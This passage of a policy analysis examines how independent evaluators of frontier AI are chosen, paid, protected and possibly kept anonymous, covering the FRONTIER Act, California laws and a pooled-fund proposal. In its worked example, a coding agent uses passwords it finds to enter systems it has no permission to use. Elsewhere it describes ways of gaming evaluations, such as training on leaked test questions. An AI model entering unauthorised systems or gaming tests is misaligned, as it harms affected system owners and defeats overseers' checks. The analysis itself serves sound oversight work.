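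This comes closer than any of the other measures to giving an evaluator's finding force over a release, but the referral only requires the Secretary to consider an order. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, who has the technical role, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The bill also makes this procedure the federal government's only way to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

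A developer can request a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary must then show that adequate evidence supports the order. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. An IVO has no equivalent procedure if the Secretary ignores its warning. In California's medical review, by contrast, the expert's determination takes effect by itself, and the losing side can challenge it only on narrow grounds.

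| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted | Enacted | Proposed | Proposed |
| Must developers take part? | No | No | Yes, if large | Yes, if very large |
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The client | The client, from the state register | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The client may, at market rates | The client may, at a reasonable rate | The developer may | The developer retains the IVO; funding rules to follow |
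| Is the evaluator named? | State designation | Public register and signed report | Report lists the staff | Responsible officer signs |
| Ban on retaliation by the developer? | No | No | No, but it must give access | No, but it must give access |
| What becomes public? | No findings required | No findings required | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report |
| After an adverse finding | No set consequence | Auditor proposes remedies | Officials receive the report | Developer must respond; referral if danger is imminent |
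| Appeal | None against the finding | None against the finding | None against the finding | Only against a government order |

### How far the bill would protect an IVO

The developer would still pick the IVO, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes as a licensed organisation "of its choice". With only about five clients in the top group, an IVO could lose a large share of its business if one left. Applicants must demonstrate their independence from the whole AI industry, but it is hard to see how an organisation that depends on fees from these companies could do so. The Under Secretary would have to settle this in the rules on funding and conflicts of interest.

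The licence, however, gives the IVO a reason to report problems even if doing so annoys the client. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the developer failed to make them. A written warning would therefore protect the IVO's business.

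The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These assessments resemble the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the bill makes them optional and does not require a random sample. If the Under Secretary rarely ordered them, IVOs would have little reason to fear a repeat check.

The bill's direct protections for IVOs concern access. A developer must provide the records, staff and systems that the IVO reasonably needs, and the IVO can report a refusal to the Attorney General. Apollo, in its dispute with OpenAI, could only complain in public. The bill does not stop a developer from replacing an IVO after a harsh report, or guarantee the IVO a minimum term.

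The text does not include whistleblower protection for the developer's employees, though the June draft did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An employee who helps an IVO would therefore depend on other laws for protection.

Developers could redact trade secrets, security details and their methods of preventing risk, among other things, but would have to describe and justify each redaction. These categories are broad, and much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report on research acceleration could probably have qualified as trade secrets. Letting someone outside the company check the redactions would be an improvement. If a federal official or a participating state attorney general considered a redaction excessive, the Under Secretary would have to review it within 30 days and could read the full report. An IVO could not start this review itself,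 but it could alert an official who can.

### Immunity from lawsuits

The bill would also protect licensed IVOs from liability if a model they assessed caused a catastrophe. The only exception would be for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Even a dishonest IVO would be immune from claims for property damage alone.

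There is a reasonable case for immunity because evaluators are small and the damage from one incident could exceed $1 billion, so few organisations might be willing to do the work without it. But the immunity covers only losses connected with a catastrophe that actually happens, so it mainly helps an IVO that failed to warn of a danger. If an IVO's strict report delayed a launch and the developer sued it for lost profits or for revealing confidential information, the IVO would not obviously be covered, because no catastrophe would have occurred.

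California's protection for medical reviewers fits the problem better because it covers anything they report in good faith and with reasonable care. A similar clause for AI evaluators would cover both reports that developers dislike and mistaken assurances that a model is safe. Neither kind of immunity would help researchers who work without a developer's invitation. They would still need the safe harbour they have been asking for.

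### The arguments over licensing and capture

The nonprofit Fathom has championed the IVO model. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) argues that technology moves too fast for legislators to set testing methods in law. It would rather have verifiers compete and improve their methods, and have the government revoke the licence of any verifier whose work fails in practice.

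Competition could also work against safety, because developers could shop for a lenient IVO as banks once shopped for credit ratings. The threat of losing its licence should discourage an IVO from being lenient, but the catastrophes that would expose its mistakes are rare, so a lenient IVO might keep its licence for years unless the government checked its work.

Fathom itself wants the bill changed to give the government tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. This would address the weakest part of the bill, the long period between a serious finding and an emergency.

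The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a federal framework that relies on private assessors, suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than private assessment. Government evaluators would not depend on developers as clients, but they would answer to politicians, who may have their own reasons to favour or punish a company. The critique also warns that an understaffed CAISI would provide little protection, because the framework requires it to evaluate models before release but lets developers go ahead if it misses the deadline.

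Kalkar and her co-authors support independent verification but think the push for it has moved faster than the work of designing it. They warn that mandates without sound institutions could lead to capture, in which the industry controls the bodies meant to check it. Two of them work for Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, and so have a stake in how this market develops. They also argue that a finding should apply to a specific version of a system in a specific use, rather than to a developer in general. The FRONTIER Act's assessments cover a company's whole framework and governance, which makes it easier to spot a failing organisation but also easier for a company to present one good report as approval of everything it makes.

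SB 813 could allow regulatory capture by AI developers. It requires the state to convene working groups to help develop its criteria, and these must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' knowledge is useful, and rival companies may monitor one another, but all developers share an interest in criteria that are easy to meet.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 as premature because the field has no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber said a register without such standards would "breed distrust". Supporters answered that businesses already rely on audited accounts and that registered auditors could provide similar confidence. The Chamber has a point about standards, since registration shows only that an auditor has filed the required information, not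 that its tests work. Under the law, registration is not a state endorsement, but customers may read it as one.

### Prospects in Congress

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said that the bills from the original package could be combined for a floor vote in December. Supporters would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January.

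Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that the new majority's AI policy was still unclear and that states might move faster than Congress. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, so it could still return under the new majority.

If the federal bill passed in its present form, it would override some of the state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the statutes the bill is meant to displace. The federal yearly audit would begin a year after enactment, so if the bill passed in 2027, it would replace the Illinois audit at about the time that audit was due to start. IVO assessments would come later, because the requirement starts a year after the government licenses the first IVO with room for a client. Most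 of the provisions in California's two laws would probably survive, because they put duties on auditors and a state agency, while the bill blocks only state rules that impose new obligations on developers.

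## A proposal for assigned evaluators, pooled fees and binding arbitration

Illinois's audit law and the FRONTIER Act both let developers choose their evaluators. In November 2026, Kalkar and colleagues proposed that developers instead pay compulsory fees into a common fund, which would assign and pay their evaluators. If a developer and an evaluator disagreed about access to information, an arbitrator would make a binding decision.

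### One evaluation, from the fee to the report

Suppose a developer plans to release a new version of its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on users' computers. Suppose also that the law requires an outside evaluation of whether the agent stays out of systems it has no permission to enter.

Under the proposal, the law requires developers to pay for evaluations in advance. Each developer's fee depends on the expected workload, including how much its models have changed, how complex the assessment is and what access the evaluator will need. A fund administrator collects the money. It operates under the oversight body that licenses evaluators but has its own governance, which excludes both developers and evaluators. Part of the money goes into a protected reserve for repeat tests, incident investigations and second opinions, which neither the companies that pay into the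 fund nor the original evaluator can veto.

The administrator then invites evaluators to bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. An independently selected committee oversees the assignment. Its members serve fixed terms and must step aside if they have a conflict of interest. The committee checks each bidder's methods, expertise, staffing and security, then compares prices only among bids that meet its requirements. If several evaluators qualify, it can rotate the work among them or hold a competition. The developer may comment on technical points in the request for bids, but it has no vote. It can object to the chosen evaluator for a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but not for being known to be strict.

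The winning plan states the question, the version of the agent, its intended use, the people it affects, the methods and the evidence the evaluator needs. The evaluator records the plan before testing begins and must justify any later change. The report must separate planned tests from exploratory work. These rules make it harder for either side to change the test after seeing some results. The oversight body checks that the evaluator requests only the information the question requires. Kalkar and colleagues take this check from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires researchers who want data from online platforms to show that their requests are necessary and proportionate.

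Halfway through the assessment, the evaluator asks for logs from the developer's offices, where staff have used the agent for months. The developer objects that the logs would reveal unreleased products, so it must propose an alternative, such as a sample with the product details removed. The evaluator records why it needs the full logs and how the assessment would suffer without them. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration authority decides whether the developer must hand over the full logs or the sample is enough. Apollo had no such arbitrator in its dispute with OpenAI.

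In this example, the evaluator finds that the agent sometimes uses passwords it finds to enter other systems. In its report, the evaluator must link this conclusion to the evidence, explain any uncertainty and describe what would show that the developer has fixed the problem. The developer can correct the fault, dispute the finding or do both. After a correction, the evaluator retests the agent and checks that the correction has not caused new faults.

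The developer might instead argue that the passwords belonged to systems the agent was allowed to enter. The fund administrator would then choose a "skilled IVO panel", one or more other licensed evaluators who had no part in the original work, to give a second opinion. The protected reserve would pay for the panel, and any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

Different readers receive different versions of the results:

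- The developer and the oversight body get the full report. If the developer needs to take corrective action, the relevant regulator or court gets it too.
- Arbitrators and second panels get the parts that concern their dispute.
- Companies that use the agent learn how it performs in their setting, without the developer's trade secrets.
- Policymakers and bodies that set standards get anonymous findings combined from many evaluations.
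- The public gets a statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, the overall result and its limitations.

This system would protect trade secrets well, but it could leave the public with less information than METR can now publish about Anthropic. Kalkar and colleagues say that companies must not suppress or alter findings, but their proposal doesn't give evaluators a separate right to publish their evidence.

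### Which decisions bind the developer

| Question | Who decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the system? | Fund administrator | The developer must accept the choice unless it shows a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications |
| What information must the developer provide? | Arbitration authority, if the two sides cannot agree | Final and legally binding |
| What does the evidence show? | Evaluator | Evidence for others to use |
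| Is a disputed finding sound? | Second panel | A further expert opinion |
| Must the developer correct or withdraw the system? | Regulator or court | Depends on its legal powers |

In California's medical reviews, the expert's conclusion binds the parties. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, decisions about access are binding, but the experts' conclusions are "evidence, not verdicts". A developer that loses before the second panel doesn't have to change anything unless a regulator or court requires it. Insurers and customers can also use the findings when deciding whether to cover or buy the system.

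Arbitrators would still have some influence over the evaluation's conclusions. If an access dispute changes the evaluation's scope, budget or criteria, the oversight body reviews the change and can involve the arbitration authority. An arbitrator who accepts a sample of the logs instead of the full set also limits what the evaluator can find.

The arbitration authority is the least developed part of the proposal. Kalkar and colleagues call for an impartial authority whose decisions are final, but they don't say who would appoint the arbitrators, how quickly they must rule or what penalty a developer would face for ignoring a ruling. They leave rules on dispute resolution to a standards-setting body. They also expect developers to still sometimes not release information, so evaluators need a way to report what they could not see.

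### Why "insufficient evidence" must be a valid result

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report that the evidence is insufficient. If evaluators can only pass or fail an agent, a developer can turn a fail into a pass by withholding logs. For example, the logs might show that the agent broke into other systems several times, while everything else the evaluator has seen looks harmless. Each report would therefore separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess.

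Evaluators must also be able to afford to give this answer. Under the proposal, they are paid in stages for following the recorded plan, whatever they conclude, and earn nothing extra for finding more faults. But one of the suggested stages is finishing data collection, so an evaluator that insists on getting missing logs could wait a long time to be paid unless the rules treat the developer's documented refusal to supply them as completing that stage.

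A developer with damaging logs still does better with "could not assess" than with a published failure, so it has reason to withhold them unless regulators and customers treat the gap at least as seriously as a bad result. Kalkar and colleagues let the people who use the report decide how much the gap matters. Brundage and colleagues are stricter. They want auditors to draw an adverse inference, which means counting it against a company when it refuses access without an adequate reason, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent.

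The adequate-reason condition matters because not every gap is deliberate. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency relied on an outside developer for data from an algorithmic system. When state auditors asked for the data, the agency did not provide credible, complete and timely records, which hampered later audits. An adverse inference could have punished the agency for gaps in records that the developer controlled. Kalkar and colleagues therefore also want the law to require developers to share information with evaluators who assess another organisation's use of their systems.

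### The funding models behind the proposal

The proposal takes its compulsory fee from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the American body that oversees auditors of listed companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and later amendments, listed companies and securities brokers must pay for the board's work, and they face legal action if they don't. This is a good precedent for making an industry pay for oversight, but a weak one for having a fund assign evaluators, because the fee pays only for the board and companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

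The second panel is modelled on a power of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an independent "skilled person". The firm always pays for the review, and in some cases it also appoints the reviewer, which brings back much of the client-pays problem. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by having the fund administrator choose the panel and pay it from the reserve. Legislators would still have to define when AI companies must undergo a review, whereas the British authority can decide for itself when one is needed.

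Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, shows how a trust can separate a company from the people who review it. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. The trust's legal entity, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees with fixed terms must agree before any contract ends early, which makes it hard for Meta to remove a member it dislikes. Meta can't take back money already in the trust, but the board relies entirely on further payments from Meta to keep operating, and those depend on Meta's goodwill.

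American drug regulation gives companies a stronger incentive to pay. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, and they cannot sell a new drug until the agency decides it is safe. The AI proposal includes a fee but does not require approval before release, so a developer could see its payments as a tax rather than the price of entering the market.

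### The main objections

No law yet requires developers to pay into such a fund. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that legislators would have to compel payment, but don't explain how to win support for this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would also accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with a fee that companies could choose to pay. An optional fee should face less opposition, but the developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join.

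Koivula and Tlaie also warned that competitors who pool money in a voluntary fund can face questions under antitrust law. They suggested that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies out of the fund's governance altogether, though the administrator would then depend more on the companies for technical comments.

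Cost is a smaller obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a basic audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous auditing several million dollars a year. These are small sums for companies with billions in revenue. But a fund would also have to cover computing, because evaluators who still needed free credits would not be financially independent. The free credits METR used for the Hugging Face investigation were worth as much as a basic audit on this estimate.

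The fund would also have few evaluators to choose from. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised workforce was only a few hundred full-time employees, including government staff. If only one or two organisations can test for biological weapons risks, a developer will be able to roughly predict who will be assigned, and the second panel may have to come from the same small group as the first evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators and developers' staff share friends, networks and ideas about which AI risks matter, so an evaluator from another organisation might repeat the first evaluator's mistake.

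Kalkar and colleagues propose increasing the number of evaluators through training, certification and grants for new entrants. In the meantime, organisations could combine their specialists or use subcontractors, with one lead evaluator responsible for the result. These measures are sensible but will take time, and Kalkar and colleagues accept that many of the bodies in their plan don't exist yet. They recommend introducing requirements in stages as evaluation methods improve.

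The administrator itself could become biased. It would control assignments and payment, and the body above it would control licences, so evaluators might try to please these two bodies instead of developers. To guard against this, a publicly accountable body would approve the fund's budget, outsiders would audit its accounts each year, and the administrator would not receive the findings. The last safeguard is incomplete, because the administrator would presumably learn what a dispute is about when choosing a panel for a disputed finding.

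A government body could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues say a standalone body might be better protected from political changes and could pay more than a government agency. They point to ABET, a nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. Unlike ABET, an AI body would have to force powerful companies to hand over secrets, so it would still need legal authority from the government.

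Developers may not need a lenient evaluator if they can narrow the question it has to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In the new proposal, developers can influence the question through their technical comments on the request for bids. If the fund published these comments, outsiders could check whether the final question had become easier.

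Speed may be the hardest problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months on average. In that time, the fund would have to collect bids, approve a plan, settle any access dispute and complete the tests. The developer's response and a possible second review would follow. A ruling on the coding agent's logs might arrive after the developer had replaced the version under test. The proposal does not delay the release while a dispute continues.

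They recognise that evaluation methods have to keep pace with new systems, but leave the schedule to further research. Brundage and colleagues suggest annual or semiannual reviews for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, and separate reviews for major releases and incidents. The regular reviews would help because an evaluator who already knew the company would have less to do before each launch. The arbitration authority would still need short deadlines, with a consequence for any developer that missed them.

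### The alternative of professional standards and disclosure

Brundage and colleagues rely more on rules for auditors than on a new system for assigning them. Developers and evaluators could adopt many of these rules by contract without waiting for legislation. The lead author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, and Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that he launched an auditing institute, AVERI, alongside the paper.

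Their recommendations include:

- a public register of auditors' conflicts of interest;
- a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, in either direction;
- a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit;
- limits on consulting work and on income from a single client;
- standard contract terms.

They allow some exceptions because experts are scarce. For example, a developer's recent employee could work on a narrow technical task as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. They also note that other fields often limit the share of a firm's annual fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, but that AI auditors may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers. These exceptions are practical, but they weaken the rules where auditors depend most on individual companies.

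An independent mediator would resolve access disputes quickly. Companies could correct factual errors in a draft report and put their objections on the record, and unresolved disagreements could go to arbitration. Brundage and colleagues do not say that the arbitrator's decision must be final and legally binding. They want a body like the PCAOB to set standards, inspect auditors' work and punish serious violations, so that their system wouldn't depend on disclosure alone.

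They are more cautious about payment than Kalkar and colleagues. They would let developers pay their auditors except at the two highest levels of assurance, which are not yet feasible. They list insurers, regulators' funds and industry levies as alternative sources of payment but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well these work. They wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

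Brundage and colleagues find insurers particularly promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Two of the paper's contributors also work for the insurer. The company could benefit if insurers became the main customers for AI audits, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

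Both groups draw on AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend would cover some of these gaps. Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Disclosure would make this pressure visible to readers but would not remove it. A fund that assigned the next evaluation would remove much of it, provided the developer also had to give the assigned evaluator access.

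## Whether AI evaluators can or should be anonymous

A common fund would stop a developer from choosing its next evaluator, but the developer would still know who wrote the last report. In California's medical reviews, the insurer never learns the reviewing physician's name, so it cannot reward or punish the physician for the decision. Whoever considers copying this for AI evaluation should first specify who must not learn the evaluator's name.

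Hiding the evaluator's name from the developer would be the most direct way to reduce developer pressure. The name would have to be hidden from the public too, because the developer can read public reports.

Hiding evaluators' names only from the public would protect them much less. It might protect them from the kind of online harassment that some workers' attorneys planned against medical reviewers. But the developer could still pressure them in all the same ways, and outsiders could no longer check them for conflicts of interest.

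A third option is to give the evaluator's name only to an independent oversight body. The developer doesn't learn the name, but the oversight body can check for conflicts of interest and compare the evaluator's conclusions across cases. California comes close to this. Maximus, the review organisation, holds the reviewers' names, and the state official in charge can use their identification numbers for audits.

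California hides only the individual reviewer's identity. Everyone knows that Maximus organised the review, but this does no harm because an insurer cannot replace Maximus. METR or Apollo would gain less from the same arrangement. It would stop a developer from rejecting a job applicant over a report they had written, but the developer could still cut off the organisation that had employed them.

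### Why medical reviewers can stay unnamed

Many physicians are qualified to judge whether a back injection is necessary. They work from a paper file and never meet the worker or the insurer. They also start from the same state guidelines, so one physician's determination probably reads much like another's. The insurer has little reason to vet them, because a worker's medical records rarely contain the insurer's trade secrets.

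An unnamed reviewer's refusal to approve a treatment is not always final either. CWCI pointed out in its brief defending the secrecy rule that a physician can request the treatment again if the relevant facts change.

### What gives an AI evaluator away

Anonymous reviewers are easier to identify in a smaller field, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a determination describes the reviewer as a California-licensed specialist in pain management, and 20 reviewers fit that description. An insurer guessing at random would have a 5% chance of identifying the right one. If only six teams could have carried out a particular test of an AI model, a developer guessing at random would have about a 17% chance, or 25% if it knew that two of the teams were busy elsewhere.

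The method may then identify the team. Suppose one of the six teams uses a certain technique in 90% of its evaluations, and each of the other five uses it in 5%. If all six were equally likely at the start, a developer that sees the technique can be about 78% sure that the first team wrote the report (0.9 / (0.9 + 5 × 0.05)). If only one team uses the technique, the developer can be certain. Style can also identify a team. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review*, a survey of research on scholarly reviewing, lists phrasing, prior knowledge and a characteristic angle among the things that reveal anonymous reviewers.

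A developer can decline to invite a team back without proof that the team wrote an anonymous report. It might also guess wrong and punish a team for someone else's report. That team could deny writing it, but if only six teams could have written it, every honest denial makes the real author easier to identify.

The developer usually hosts the tests, so it can learn about an evaluation from them as well as from the report. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that outsiders commonly reach a model through an interface that the developer runs, which could let the developer watch everything they do. An intermediary could submit the questions under its own name, but thousands of questions about engineering viruses would still point to one of the few teams that test for biological weapons risks.

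Deeper evaluations make anonymity even harder. Developers want to vet anyone who will see their most valuable secrets, and OpenAI reportedly approves individual members of assessors' teams in many cases. Evaluators also have to talk to the developer's staff, as the Hugging Face investigators did at OpenAI. An embedded team has desks and staff accounts, so many of the developer's employees may know who its members are.

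### What happens when reviewers are named

The closest experimental evidence comes from medical journals, where outside experts called peer reviewers advise editors on whether to publish a paper. Traditionally, the paper's authors don't learn who reviewed it. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers chose two reviewers for each of 125 papers and randomly selected which one would have to agree to be named to the authors.

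Editors at a journal who did not know which reviews were anonymous rated the quality of named and anonymous reviews almost equally, at an average of 3.09 and 3.06 out of 5. However, 35% of the reviewers whom the journal asked to be named declined to review, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. AI evaluation is a small field, so a similar loss of evaluators could seriously weaken it.

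The scores measured how thorough and constructive a review was, not whether it was correct. An earlier experiment, which van Rooyen and colleagues describe, came closer to measuring correctness by having 221 reviewers comment on the same paper, which contained deliberate errors. Reviewers who knew the authors would learn their names were no better at finding the errors than those who stayed anonymous.

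Naming reviewers may make them more lenient, though. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of several randomised trials. In most of them, authors learned their reviewer's name. Named reviewers wrote slightly better reports, but their odds of recommending rejection were 44% lower. If anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 40 papers out of 100, named reviewers would recommend rejecting about 27, with a plausible range of 18 to 39. The trials also differed considerably.

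Nobody checked whether the papers that anonymous reviewers rejected deserved rejection, so the named reviewers may have been too kind or the anonymous ones too harsh. But regulators would worry more if naming AI evaluators made them kinder than if it made them harsher, because the public bears most of the risk when an evaluator is too kind.

A later *BMJ* trial tested whether reviewers behave differently when the public might also learn their names. By then the journal normally gave authors their reviewers' signed reports. In *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might ...*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told a randomly chosen group of reviewers that their reports might also appear on the journal's website. Across 471 papers, this made no significant difference to the quality of the reviews or to how often reviewers recommended acceptance. Reviewers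 in this group spent an average of 182 minutes on each paper, compared with 157 minutes for the other reviewers.

These reviewers may have been unusually comfortable with openness, since 55% of the people the journal approached had declined to take part. The journal also invited reviewers and authors to report any harm from naming reviewers, and received one report in nearly five years. The researchers thought reports might be rare because general medicine has a very large pool of reviewers, which makes personal feuds less likely than in a small field. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of research on open publishing, describes a simulation that supports this concern about feuds. In the simulation, naming reviewers lowered quality when they competed strongly and paid close attention to status, although its creators called the result highly hypothetical.

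Company audits also provide evidence about naming reviewers publicly. A company knows which partner at the accounting firm leads its audit, but investors often did not know until a US rule that took effect in 2017 required firms to disclose the partner's name. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), supporters expected the rule to make partners more accountable and help investors judge their records. Opponents replied that partners already faced strict internal controls and outside oversight.

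Studies of the rule disagree. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found better audits and higher fees in the rule's first year, but audits might have improved that year anyway. To allow for this, *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues) compared companies covered by the rule with companies that had published their accounts just before it took effect. It found no significant change in audit quality attributable to the rule.

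European results are similarly mixed. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) studied a British requirement that the lead partner sign the audit report. In its first year, auditors issued more qualified reports, in which they state reservations about a company's accounts. But *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner* detected no substantial change after the Netherlands introduced a similar requirement. *Engagement partner identification format and audit quality* suggests that the American results may be weak because strict regulation had already left little room for improvement.

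The findings from journals and audits are compatible if the effect of naming reviewers depends on who learns their names. Reviewers may object less when the person they criticise will know who they are. When that person already knows, publishing the reviewers' names seems to do little harm, and the British auditors became more willing to object after theirs were published. Since a developer nearly always knows who evaluated its models, keeping the evaluator's name from the public would probably not make the evaluator more willing to object.

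### What a public name is worth

Evaluators with a public reputation risk damaging it if they give in to pressure. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* makes this argument for the company's own service, which assesses AI answers about politics and news. Forum AI uses no anonymous experts and says that its experts' public standing makes "quiet capture, pressure, or expedient compromise materially harder". The company has an obvious interest in saying so and offers no evidence that its experts resist pressure better than others. The argument is still plausible, because readers who catch an expert slanting one report may stop trusting that expert's other reports.

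Reputation keeps evaluators honest only if honesty brings them work. For Gujarat's pollution auditors, a reputation for leniency probably brought in more work than one for honesty. Reputation also depends on someone discovering evaluators' mistakes, which can take years when the danger is rare. Naming evaluators publicly is therefore more useful when someone other than the developer assigns the work and other teams sometimes repeat it.

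Naming evaluators also has practical uses. Readers can take Accenture's business with Anthropic into account only because they know that Faculty is doing the evaluation and that Accenture owns Faculty. Apollo's head of research could complain publicly about access because it was public knowledge that Apollo was assessing OpenAI. An anonymous evaluator would have to complain through an intermediary or reveal its identity.

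In the Zuniga case, the California official in charge of medical reviews argued that a party's interest in merely knowing who the reviewer was carried little weight. That argument is easier to accept when the parties can read the evidence and reasoning. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic could not, and without METR's name they would have had even less reason to trust its conclusions.

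### Hiding the test instead of the tester

Even a named evaluator may need to keep its tests secret. If a developer sees the questions, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then score well without being any safer. A developer that knows how a test will be scored can also raise the score without improving the system being tested. For example, it could make a system that detects dangerous requests catch more of them by flagging many harmless ones too. Some tests also contain information that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

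Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in some Volkswagen cars used steering position, speed and other signals to recognise an official test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail. An AI developer usually knows when evaluators are at work and controls the system throughout, so it wouldn't need software to detect a test.

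A "mutual privacy problem" arises when each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need to examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which the developer wants to protect from theft. The developer wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and handling secrets safely. Watching the evaluator's work would provide this assurance but could also reveal the test questions.

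Some developers promise certain customers that they won't store their queries. Bucknall and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this promise covers evaluations, or whether an evaluator could verify it. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's older o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and withheld their fully private set. METR's staff embedded at Anthropic similarly depend partly on Anthropic not to look at their notes and drafts, because they use company hardware.

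An intermediary could run the tests, confirm to the developer that the evaluator followed the rules, and send the evaluator the results. The developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Secure hardware might eventually do part of the intermediary's job, but an early demonstration could run only standard benchmark tests and still required the developer to reveal the model's architecture to the evaluator.

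Secrecy can make evaluations less effective, because the developer often knows best how to test its own model. After METR (then under another name) evaluated an early Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more concerning behaviour if it had known their methods in advance. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could provide much of this help without seeing the tests, by giving evaluators more access and information. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would stay more independent.

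Other scientists also need to check whether the tests are any good. An accreditation body could inspect them in confidence, or the evaluator could publish its methods once it no longer needed the questions. Keeping a test secret until it is over is much easier than keeping the tester's identity secret, and it would protect a well-known evaluator such as METR just as well as an unknown team.

### Named testers and an unnamed panel

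A regulator could keep the testers' names public while hiding the names of the people who make the final safety judgement. This would separate gathering facts from analysing them, two jobs that Buck of Redwood Research doubts one organisation needs to do. An evaluation could run as follows:

1. Named testers examine the model, question the developer's staff and write up the evidence, including anything the developer refused to show them. They do not say whether the risk is acceptable.
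2. The developer corrects factual errors and can add evidence of its own.
3. An oversight body draws three people from a standing list. It knows their names and checks their investments, past jobs and personal ties, but identifies them to everyone else only by a code.
4. The panel reads the record in the oversight body's secure offices. It sends any questions in writing through that body, and both the testers and the developer see the answers.
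5. The panel publishes its conclusion and reasons under its members' codes.

With 60 people on the list, each would have a 5% chance of sitting on a given panel, the same as the chance of guessing the physician in the earlier example. A list of 60 people is more realistic than 60 testing teams, because panel members need to understand the evidence but don't have to be able to break into a company's monitoring system. The list could include statisticians, academics and safety engineers from other industries. Fewer people would be suitable for a highly technical dispute, though, and a distinctive writing style could still identify a panel member.

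The oversight body could look for conflicts of interest that the losing side cannot see. Zuniga could not look for them because he didn't know who his reviewers were. It could also use the codes to find panel members who almost always side with developers. Publishing the names several years later would let outsiders check this work, but it would also give a panel member who hoped to work for the developer one day a reason to be lenient.

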